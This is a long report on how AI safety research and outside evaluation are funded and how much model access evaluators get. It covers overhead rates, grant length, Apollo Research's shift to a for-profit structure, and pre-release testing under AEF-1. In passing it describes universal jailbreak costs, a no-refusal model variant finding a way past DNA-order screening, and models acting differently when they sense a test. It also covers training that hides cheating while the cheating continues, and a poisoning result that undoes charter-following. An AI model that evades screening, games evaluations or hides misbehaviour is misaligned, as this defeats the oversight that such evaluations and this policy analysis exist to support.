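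These protections ran out with the fiscal year on 30 September, but a stopgap law has extended them to 11 December 2026. Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) confirms that the law also stops the budget office from finalising its grant rule until then. The rule would leave negotiated rates in place, according to the American Council on Education (2026), though Research!America's *OMB Impact on Federal Research* (2026) notes that it would give agencies a new instruction about indirect costs. In November, Congress had not decided what protection would follow the stopgap law, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

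NSF pays an AI safety group at an American university with a 50% rate $450,000 for the invented project under the negotiated system, and would pay $345,000 under the cap. But a good rate only helps groups that win a grant, and the House committee's bill for 2027 would cut NSF's budget by 20%, to $7 billion, while keeping the negotiated rates. The president asked for a 55% cut.

### What foundations pay

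The foundations that fund AI safety pay overheads at rates similar to those that universities fought in court. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overheads to 10% of direct costs, and a university can't add overheads to money it passes on to partners. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* describes the limit as non-negotiable and gives 15% as the usual rate for other organisations. At these rates, the invented project would bring a university $330,000 and a nonprofit $345,000.

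Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, also set a 10% limit on indirect costs in its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, which offered grants of up to $5 million or more over one to three years. If all the direct costs are eligible, a university with a 50% indirect rate that wins $5 million gets about $450,000 towards overheads of $2.3 million and has to find the other $1.8 million itself. This shortfall grows with each such grant the university wins. Schmidt Sciences also offers computing power, software engineers and credits for using commercial models, which may save a team a lot of money but don't cover the cost of buildings.

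The gap can be smaller than this even when limits on indirect costs are low. Coefficient Giving counts a cost as indirect only if the organisation does not allocate it directly to a project or identify it with one. An evaluator that can show how much of its rent or security bill belongs to a project may therefore be able to list that amount as a direct cost. This takes careful bookkeeping, which small organisations may not have the staff to do.

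The Ford Foundation has admitted that its old 10% limit on overhead did not cover its grantees' real costs. It called the pretence that projects can run on such rates the "overhead fiction" and said it had willingly taken part. It gave the example of a local government that awarded extra points to applicants with low overheads and ended up paying the winners 5% for overhead. Applicants who compete this way learn to understate their costs, and the next funder takes the understated figure as normal.

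Britain's public funders of AI safety are more generous, at least on paper. UK AISI offers applicants to the Alignment Project several options, one of which is a flat 20% of labour costs. With $240,000 in salaries, this would add $48,000 to the invented project and bring the total to $348,000, almost the same as under a cap of 15% of all direct costs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs high-risk research, went further and promised in its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines* (2025) to fund 100% of project costs. So a grant can pay as well as a full-cost contract if the funder wants it to.

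### What a cost-based price leaves out

An evaluator that charges exactly what its work costs can't build up a reserve for periods without income, even if it always has another client waiting. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) gave six months of spending as the minimum reserve the organisation wanted. For the invented evaluator, six months of spending is $450,000. If clients agreed to pay 10% above cost, it would need ten six-month contracts, or five years without a gap, to save that much.

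Project grants don't help a team build reserves either. A team that underspends a restricted grant from Coefficient Giving has to return the rest or ask for an extension. Core funding is much better for this purpose.

Raising pay is also difficult. The evaluator can include higher salaries in its next price, but it usually has to hire people before it knows whether a client will accept that price. Raising the four researchers' pay by half would add $120,000 to the project's direct costs. A developer might accept this, since it pays its own researchers far more, but a foundation that compares the budget with those of university groups might object.

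Cost recovery also doesn't pay for research that no client has ordered. In 2024, Apollo was working on a new interpretability method, meant to break a model's parameters into simple parts that each do a recognisable job. The team spent six months developing it on toy models. Apollo argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier companies, and that an outside organisation should test and criticise those methods. A developer has little reason to commission such work, and Apollo was looking for a large philanthropic funder.

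In principle, an evaluator could include some of this research in its overheads. American defence contractors can charge part of their own research to government contracts this way. But a developer that saw the charge on an invoice might ask for a say in the research, or ask the evaluator to remove the charge.

### Apollo Research takes on investors

Apollo mainly studies *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to do what people want. At the end of 2024, when it was 18 months old, it already had income from foundation and donor grants and from commercial contracts with governments and frontier developers. It had kept close to its budget and had enough money to operate for about nine months.

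Apollo's contracts with several of the richest companies in the field did not give it the security it wanted, and it was still looking for recurring long-term commitments of at least a million dollars from philanthropic funders. Its leaders still spent so much time raising money that their technical work and management suffered, and they wanted to hire more people and pay "less uncompetitive" salaries.

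In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. It explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, that safety research needed to happen on a much larger scale, and that it expected AI safety to become a big market, which it wanted to help shape (Apollo Research, 2026).

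The investment firm 50Y led the first round of funding, which attracted more money than Apollo wanted to take. The investment pays for a separate product team, whose first job is to build tools for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents. Apollo said it would keep expanding its research, and that philanthropy would still fund part of that research and some of its governance work. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors had paid for much of that work, so a price that was too low would have turned their gifts into a subsidy for the investors.

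Few evaluators can raise as much from donors as METR has, but investors can pay for things that cost recovery doesn't cover, such as a reserve, better salaries and products that no client has ordered yet. They do so because they expect a share of later profits. They can also provide money quickly. The evaluator Vals AI, which was for-profit from the start, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported.

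The objection to product income is that it gives an evaluator new interests. A common worry about fees is that evaluators will start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour, as Andrew Freedman of Fathom put it to CNBC. The same worry applies to product sales. Apollo plans to offer its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, some of which may be developers it evaluates. Apollo would find it harder to risk losing a large order from one of them than a single evaluation fee, and the order could breach the AI researchers' September condition on other business with developers.

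Product sales could also give Apollo a commercial reason to make its findings sound alarming, because a company that sells protection against scheming benefits when people believe that models scheme. But if hundreds of ordinary businesses bought the tools, Apollo would depend less on any one developer as a client.

Apollo's main safeguard is to reserve some board seats for *mission directors*, who are independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put its mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. He holds one of three seats, and a second mission director will join if the board grows to six, which would keep their share at a third. Apollo has not announced that mission directors can block a decision on their own. It could make the arrangement easier to trust by publishing which frontier developers buy its products and what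 share of its income they provide.

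## What longer and shorter funding does to research

A contract that covers the full cost of the research keeps a team employed only until the contract ends, and how much time the team has may affect what it is willing to try. Economists have studied this mostly in American universities, especially in biomedical research, so their results apply only partly to AI safety.

### Why length should matter

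New methods usually cost researchers results at first. Suppose a familiar method produces a useful result in half of all years, while a new one has a 30% chance of working in its first year. If it works, it produces a useful result in 90% of later years. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The average number of useful results then depends on the funding:

| Funding | Familiar method | New method |
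|---|---|---|
| Two years guaranteed | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Five years guaranteed | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| Five years, but the money stops if the first year brings no result | 1.50 | 1.38 |

Two years are too short for the new method to make up for its poor start. Five guaranteed years are long enough, and the new method then produces an average of 0.3 + 4 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 2.78 results. But a strict review after the first year makes the familiar method the better choice, even if the grant could run for five years. A funder that wants researchers to explore therefore has to tolerate early failure as well as offer more time.

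The example simplifies a theory of incentives associated with the economists Bengt Holmström and Gustavo Manso. The theory also implies that people with guaranteed money may work less hard. A funder that can't stop a failing project may also have to keep paying for it for four more years.

An evaluator on six-month contracts is close to the case in the third row of the table. If it uses its first contract to try a new test that doesn't work, the developer may not offer a second contract, so the evaluator will probably run tests it already trusts.

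### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best-known test of the theory compares two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed scientists for five-year terms (later extended to seven) and usually renewed them at least once. It funded the person rather than a particular project, was lenient at the first review, and phased out funding if it did not renew them. NIH funded defined projects, reviewed them on shorter cycles, and was much less forgiving when early work failed.

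*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing well, the study compared the 73 with just under 400 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with average NIH grantees.

The economists estimated each scientist's chance of winning an HHMI appointment from their record up to that point, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. They then compared how the two groups changed over time. If HHMI scientists went from four papers a year to seven while similar prize winners went from four to five, the estimated effect would be two papers a year.

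HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. The keywords on their papers were newer and differed more from those on their earlier work, which suggests that they moved into new topics.

The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because total output rose by about as much, so flops made up roughly the same share of papers as they would have otherwise. The larger share of very highly cited papers and the change of topics fit the theory better.

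Because HHMI didn't assign its funding randomly, its selectors may have spotted promise that didn't show in publication records, in which case some of these scientists would have done better on any grant. HHMI's prestige could also have attracted citations. And HHMI offered more money and freedom as well as more time, so the study doesn't show how much the extra years mattered. For AI safety, the study supports giving excellent researchers more time, money and freedom together, but it is much weaker evidence for extending an ordinary project grant from two years to four.

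### What professors would do with more time

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed 4,175 research-active professors in all major fields at about 150 American institutions to separate the effects of a grant's length from those of its size. Each professor considered a hypothetical grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with both figures set at random, and chose the two most important changes it would let them make to their research.

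Doubling the length of a grant cut the share of professors who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. On average, length had no clear effect on the share who chose riskier projects. Longer grants did encourage risk among tenured professors, for whom the effect of doubling the length was about seven points larger than for untenured ones. An untenured professor whose job is up for review in two years may gain little freedom from a six-year grant.

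Realistic changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's size or length shifted these choices by only one or two points. Larger grants also made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to pursue new directions, so a few large awards may produce less exploration than many small ones.

In a second experiment, professors said how much money they would give up for a longer grant. Myers and Tham described the value of a grant with this formula, where A is the amount, D is the length in years and γ is the weight professors put on money:

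value = A^γ × D^(1−γ)

They estimated γ at about 0.77. Two grants are then equally attractive when

second amount = first amount × (first length ÷ second length)^((1−γ)/γ)

The first grant offered averaged $782,000 over 3.5 years. The average professor would accept about $57,000 (7%) less in exchange for one more year (29% more time). The smaller grant would be $782,000 × (3.5 ÷ 4.5)^0.30, or about $725,000.

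So professors value money far more than time, which seems to count against the view that short grants are the main problem. But these professors already had an average of $431,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years and expected to raise more. When one grant ends, most of them still have a salary and a laboratory, whereas staff at a small AI safety nonprofit often have neither.

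In the experiment, researchers also valued extra grant time more if they needed little equipment, disliked risk or had trouble raising money elsewhere. All three could easily apply to a mathematician working on honest training. Long grants may therefore do more by attracting such people than by changing how established professors work. However, the findings come from answers to hypothetical questions, and only about 3% of the professors contacted completed the survey.

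### Quick money and interrupted money

Fast Grants, a programme that the economist Tyler Cowen helped start during the Covid-19 pandemic, aimed to get money to scientists within days. Of 81 recipients who answered a survey, 64% said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months, according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Recipients had reason to speak well of a funder that had just paid them, but even so, a quick, small grant can evidently make a big difference in an emergency.

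The same scientists were unhappy with their other funding. More than half spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The second answer concerns freedom over how to use the money, which a grant of any length can allow or restrict.

Short grants can also pay for adventurous work. NSF used to run a programme of small, quick grants for exploratory research, and an analysis described by the Good Science Project found that one in ten led to transformative results. Without the same figure for ordinary grants, it's hard to judge how good that is, but it is some evidence that short funding doesn't always make researchers cautious. However, these grants were meant to pay for exploration, unlike a contract for a set of test results.

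A break in funding does seem to cause serious damage. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) looked at laboratories that had renewed NIH's main research grant, which lasts four or five years. More than 20% of them waited over 30 days for the new money to arrive. The study used tax and census records to compare what happened to staff at the delayed laboratories with what happened to staff at similar laboratories that had no delay.

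In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made staff three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was largest for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points, while professors kept their jobs. About half of those who stopped working in the United States appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

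Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so even a month or two may be enough to make people leave. One professor told the researchers that a technician had taken another job by the time the money came through. The study detected no loss of staff at laboratories with a second large grant.

This matters for evaluators, who may face unpaid months between contracts. Over five years, a team on a five-year grant faces one renewal, while a team on six-month contracts faces ten. If each renewal carried a 20% risk of delay, the chance of at least one gap would be 20% for the first team and 89% for the second. The real difference is probably smaller, because developers may pay faster than NIH and an evaluator with several clients can overlap contracts. The results for laboratories with two grants also suggest that a second source of income protects a team about as well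 as a longer award.

### One grant and the models released meanwhile

The models that AI safety researchers study change every few months, a problem most biomedical research doesn't have. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows how much models can change during a single funding round. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a release from a nonprofit that tests models' safeguards, lists the leading models in July 2026.

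| Date | The Alignment Project | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | The call opens | OpenAI releases GPT-5 a week later |
| November 2025 | The fund plans to decide | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 20 February 2026 | The institute announces the first awards | Google has just released Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| July to September 2026 | Research is under way, and an early paper appears in September | In late July, the leaders are Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 |

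The September paper came almost 14 months after the call, and nearly half of that time passed before the awards became public. None of the four leading models of July 2026 was available when the call came out. A three-year project from the same round would run until about 2029.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) credits the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving for funding. It may not be the fund's first paper. Most of its experiments used Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5-Air, open-weight models that were both more than a year old when the paper came out. The researchers had good reason to use open models, because they needed to retrain versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and the leading developers don't release those.

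AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. A grant-funded team that relies on open models starts with this delay and then adds the time it takes to win the grant, do the work and write it up.

### Which answers last

How much the delay matters depends on the question, and proofs stay useful longest. In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) traces the idea back to 2018. By 2024, theorists had shown that a limited judge could check complex claims this way with far less effort than solving them alone would take. A dishonest debater might still win by hiding an error in an argument too tangled to check. Work from 2025 showed that, under certain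 conditions, an honest debater could beat this tactic without much more computing power than its opponent. The 2026 paper adds that debaters who argue honestly can still pass on information they shouldn't.

None of these results depends on a particular model, so eight years of new models have not made the early results obsolete. They could fail to apply if future systems don't meet the assumptions in the proofs. Theory from other fields can last even longer. Dirk Bergemann and colleagues' *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), whose title closely matches that of one of the Alignment Project's awards, draws on 1988 research on auctions.

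Findings about training methods probably hold for several generations of models, as long as developers keep using similar methods. Baines and colleagues studied *alignment midtraining*, in which a model is trained on many documents about how it should behave before it learns to follow instructions. They taught a model to assign ships to trade routes according to a charter of fair rules. After further training on examples where the charter and profit favoured the same ship, the model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When the team changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour profit, the model followed the charter in only 13% of those cases, though it still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

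The same weakness appeared in models of different sizes, which is a reason to expect it in newer ones. But when the team used a different model and replaced training on examples with reinforcement learning, even the unaltered task produced a small preference for profit. The paper also acknowledges that frontier developers may do midtraining differently. Its general warning that a little contrary training can undo a lot of earlier training will probably stay true for longer than the exact percentages.

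Measurements of a particular product go out of date fastest. FAR.AI looked for *universal jailbreaks*, reusable prompts that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a category. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one for either model would cost more than $14,200. These figures matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to release or use one of those models, but a single update could make them wrong. FAR.AI's collection of more than 60 attack techniques, and the software that combines them, can be used to test the next model.

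A three-year grant is a good way to build and maintain the tools that produce jailbreak scores, but a poor way to fund a single score. Short projects suit individual measurements, provided the team that knows how to make them still exists when the next model is released.

### If very capable AI arrives soon

Some people in AI safety expect AI systems that can do most research themselves within a few years, so they object to long grants. If a funder opened a call for proposals in January 2027 and moved at the Alignment Project's pace, it would announce awards that summer, and a three-year project would finish in 2030. If developers had built such systems in 2029, the project's result would come too late to affect how those systems were trained.

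This argument is strong even for someone who is unsure when the decisive systems will arrive. If there is a 50% chance that they arrive before the project finishes, and its result is useless if they do, that result would have to be twice as valuable as one available today for the project to be equally worth funding. At 80%, it would have to be five times as valuable.

AI systems may also take over some of the work that long grants now fund. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. If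 agents continue to do this well, a funder could reasonably choose to spend its money on computing power next year rather than on a PhD student until 2031.

The people in that experiment had at most eight hours each, however, so it compares AI with a day of human work rather than years of it. It also covered only failures that existing tests can measure. It is harder to judge whether a set of experiments shows that a model isn't scheming, because no benchmark can check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that assessing such evidence takes human judgment, and that several pieces of automated research may share the same mistake. Treating them as independent would then make people too confident that the system is safe. Long human projects look most worthwhile on questions like this, which people will need to have thought about before the automated results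 arrive.

The other reply to the argument from short timelines is that a long grant produces more than a final report. People who work on today's models can use the ideas of the 2018 debate researchers, who had no such models to test them on. Researchers on a three-year grant also publish along the way, as the early Alignment Project paper shows, and learn skills they can use on later models. If very capable AI does arrive in 2029, a team that has worked together since 2027 will be more useful than one that a developer or government tries to assemble at that point. The study of interrupted NIH grants gives some idea of how hard it is to get researchers back once they have left.

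But trained people are only useful in an emergency if they can change direction quickly. A grant with milestones written in 2027 would waste much of their value unless it let them drop the original plan. Funders worried about short timelines can also cut the wait before work starts without cutting the award, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution.

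## What access to models each route gives

A long-term grant usually gives a research team no more access to a frontier developer's models than any paying customer has. An agreement with the developer can give the team access to unreleased versions and internal records, though often only for a few days. How much this difference matters depends on what the team wants to find out.

### Eight levels of access

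The lowest *access level* is the public product, such as a chatbot on a website. A researcher can use it to find out what ordinary users experience, for example whether the chatbot goes along with a user's delusions over a long conversation. But typing conversations by hand is slow, and the developer can change the product at any time.

A *programming interface* (API) lets a researcher's own software send thousands of prompts to a model and record the answers. The researcher can then measure how often the model does something, such as refuse dangerous biology questions. In one test in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

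With *fine-tuning* access, researchers can train the model further on their own examples to test how easily someone could train away its safeguards. If a few hundred examples are enough to stop a model refusing, its refusals offer little protection against anyone who can fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests.

*Visible reasoning* is the working that many models write out before they answer. It helps researchers judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, since the reasoning sometimes mentions that suspicion. According to NPR, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. However, developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which could easily leave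 out any mention of a test.

A model's *weights* are its parameters, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers with access to either can try to tell whether a model's wrong answer is a lie or a mistake. They give the model many true and false statements, look for a difference in the activations between the two, and then check which group the activations resemble when the model gives a wrong answer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside evaluators need substantial access to a model's internals to find hidden vulnerabilities, with controls to protect against cyberattacks and insiders. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so these controls are necessary.

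Checkpoints can show when a behaviour began. If a model flatters users in its April checkpoint but not in its March one, a researcher knows which weeks of training to look at.

Training data and reward records show what training encouraged, including whether a run rewarded deception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also raises the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. For example, a developer might notice that a model's reasoning mentions cheating and penalise those mentions. The mentions would disappear, but the cheating might continue. An evaluator who read only the finished model's reasoning would see no sign of cheating, while one with the reward records could see that the developer had penalised mentions of it.

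The highest level is access to internal staff and documents, which lets researchers study the company as well as the model. METR's guidance covers whether a developer's own AI agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them. That depends on which systems the agents can reach, who reviews their work, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm, none of which researchers could learn from a full copy of the weights.

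A researcher can have a high level of access without all the lower ones, and what they can learn also depends on which version of the model they test. For the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology prompts and supplied a "railfree" variant, which has not learned to refuse requests. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version intended for release refused. The railfree variant reliably found a method that evaded one commercial tool, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. A researcher with an ordinary API account would have seen only the refusal, and could not have told whether the model could do the task.

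| Access level | Closed model, paid for or with free credits | Open-weight model | What an agreement with the developer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Yes | Only if a company offers one | Testing before release |
| Programming interface | Yes, with the usual filters | Yes, on the researcher's own or rented computers | Unreleased versions, with filters off |
| Fine-tuning | Some models, within the developer's limits | Yes | Variants without learned refusals |
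| Visible reasoning | Often only a summary | In full | The full text |
| Activations or weights | No | Yes | Rarely these, because of the risk of theft |
| Checkpoints | No | From a few projects | Several versions from before release |
| Training data and reward records | No | Usually not | Records of particular training runs |
| Staff and documents | No | No | Interviews and internal documents |

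### What grant-holders can get

A grant-holder who wants to study closed models can pay for API use out of the grant or ask a developer for free credits. OpenAI and Anthropic both give credits to outside researchers. Credits lower the cost of an experiment but don't change the researcher's level of access to the model.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, gives fellows no access to OpenAI's internal systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. Mentors may tell fellows useful things about how OpenAI trains its models, but fellows can't check these against the company's records. METR's staff, by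 contrast, work inside developers without taking a fee.

The fellowship isn't especially quick either. Applications closed on 3 May, more than four months before the start.

Researchers have more freedom on university computers, because they can run and alter any open-weight model. But the largest open models need a lot of expensive hardware, so many groups rely on national programmes. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource offers computing time and credits from companies, but it still has no permanent basis in law.

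The form of this support may affect which models researchers choose. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited AI models, comparing the funding each paper acknowledged with the models it used. The differences below are in percentage points, adjusted for field, year and some other features of each paper.

| Support acknowledged in the paper | Difference in open-weight use |
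|---|---|
| Company credits | −3.8 |
| Donated hardware or supercomputer time | +1.1 |
| Public funding only | +5.0 |
| Private funding only | −0.3 (no detectable difference) |

Papers with company credits were also 4.1 points more likely to rely on a model available only through an API. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this is because researchers can run any model they choose on a donated chip but can spend credits only on one company's platform.

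Causation could just as plausibly run the other way, since researchers who already want to use a closed model have more reason to apply for credits. The result is also fragile. Credit-holders tended to use larger models, and adjusting for model size reduced the difference in open-weight use to 1.9 points. Among papers with complete data on authors' countries, the difference fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits.

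The study covers all of science and groups companies with philanthropic foundations as "private funding", so it can't show whether a safety researcher with a foundation grant picks different models from one funded by OpenAI. A move towards closed models also means something different in AI safety. Using a closed model makes a chemist's work harder to reproduce, perhaps for only a small gain in convenience, whereas a safety researcher may need that particular model because millions of people use it. I worry less that credits will draw safety researchers towards closed models than that credits let them see too little of those models.

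### Models that are not on general sale

Researchers can't use credits on a model that the developer doesn't sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company had already limited who could use its strongest models. When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, only a limited set of trusted organisations could use it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company later delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against hacking and unauthorised actions by the model.

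These precautions are reasonable because a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks is dangerous if criminals get access to it, and the developer can't recall it once they have used it. But each restriction makes an agreement with the developer more valuable. When a model is unavailable to the public, the developer's staff may already be using it and a few chosen evaluators may be testing it, while a university team with a government grant has to study its predecessor.

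Open-weight models don't close this gap. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, measured from the closed model's release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, open models are seven to ten months behind what the developer has.

Developers could include more academic researchers in limited releases. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter on evaluators' independence, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, similarly calls for broader access for independent researchers, in addition to evaluators who work inside the companies. A developer would have to vet each group's security, and a small university team might struggle to pass. Vetting 50 such teams would still be much easier than hosting them all inside the company.

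### An agreement may still provide too little time

Evaluators with an agreement can test a model before its release, but they often have to rush. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its Astra test to fit the five business days it was promised, but got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

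Some tests fit into four days, such as multiple-choice questions, which software can put to a model overnight. It takes longer to set up tasks in which the model writes code and uses biological design tools, and longer still for virologists to question it by hand. If a result looks odd, the evaluator has to work out whether the fault is in the model or the test.

SecureBio had more time with Astra's successor. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

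| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It receives updated versions intended for release |
| 13 November | It delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio had 15 working days from first access to final report. It tested an early variant with OpenAI's outer filters switched off and found that the model rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening, although earlier models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

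Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably never have noticed the problem, and a researcher with API credits couldn't have found it. But if someone had got past the outer filters, nothing else would have stopped the model from answering. On a four-day schedule, SecureBio might still have spotted the missing refusals but would have had little chance to test the repair before release.

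Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that evaluators have to work fast because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

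The guideline that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days comes from AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published it. SecureBio co-developed the standard, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The Forum lists work by both organizations and an evaluation by Transluce, a research nonprofit, as early examples of adoption.

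SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard, under five headings:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will get, and also asks for versions without safeguards. It discloses what it received and states in its public report if this was not enough.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for others. Payment never depends on the results, and no developer may control its work.
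- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report.
- **Transparency.** It describes the tests, the settings, the results and the length of access in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
- **Sensitive information.** Developers see the report before publication and can ask for the removal of confidential business information, but not of unfavourable findings. SecureBio also tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

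By this account, SecureBio sometimes works under a cost-recovery contract and sometimes for nothing, and follows the same rules on publication either way.

AEF-1 binds the evaluator much more than the developer. OpenAI could provide four days of access instead of 20 without breaking any promise under the standard, and SecureBio could comply by disclosing this. The disclosure is still valuable because the public would not otherwise know about the missing day. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets each company decide when to use them.

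Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds the standard too weak even as a set of rules for evaluators. The standard's checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those who have just left or are about to join. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks anyway, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them, but the checklist would allow another evaluator to leave them out.

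Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address the influence of future access. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to judge this one leniently, even if it receives no fee. A longer disclosure form would reveal this pressure but not remove it, since the developer would still decide whom to invite back. Clearer rules about what evaluators get to see would help more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says future assessments need clearer standards than METR's pilot achieved for what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

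### When an open-weight model is enough

A grant-holder can avoid these negotiations by studying open-weight models, which are often the better choice for questions about how training methods work in general. Baines and colleagues, for example, could not have run their midtraining experiments through the leading developers' APIs, however much credit they had.

Open weights also let one team of researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and give it to a second team that doesn't know the goal. The second team tries to find it by reading the model's reasoning, examining its activations or fine-tuning it. Because the first team knows the right answer, it can tell which methods work. Researchers can't check their methods this way on a commercial model, because nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows whether the model has a hidden goal.

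The main doubt is whether the results carry over to frontier models. A method that exposes a hidden goal in a small model might fail on one that is better at recognising tests. Researchers can repeat the experiment on open models of several sizes. If the method works less well on larger models, it may also fail on frontier models. Even if it works equally well on all of them, researchers still need to test it on a frontier model, which requires the developer's help if the method uses activations.

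Open-weight models are also the right models to study when the question is how they could be misused. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the original developer can't add a filter later. Researchers can test what a criminal could do with such a model without asking anyone's permission.

Open models are a poor substitute when researchers want to know what the newest models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on SecureBio's test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine points more than OpenAI's previous flagship. Testing an open model several months behind could not have revealed that increase. Researchers also can't use an open model to establish whether a particular company's product is safe, because the product's outer filters run on the company's own servers. An API account is usually enough to test the product as customers receive it, as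 FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks showed. To test the filters and the model's own refusals separately, an evaluator needs the developer to switch off some of these safeguards.

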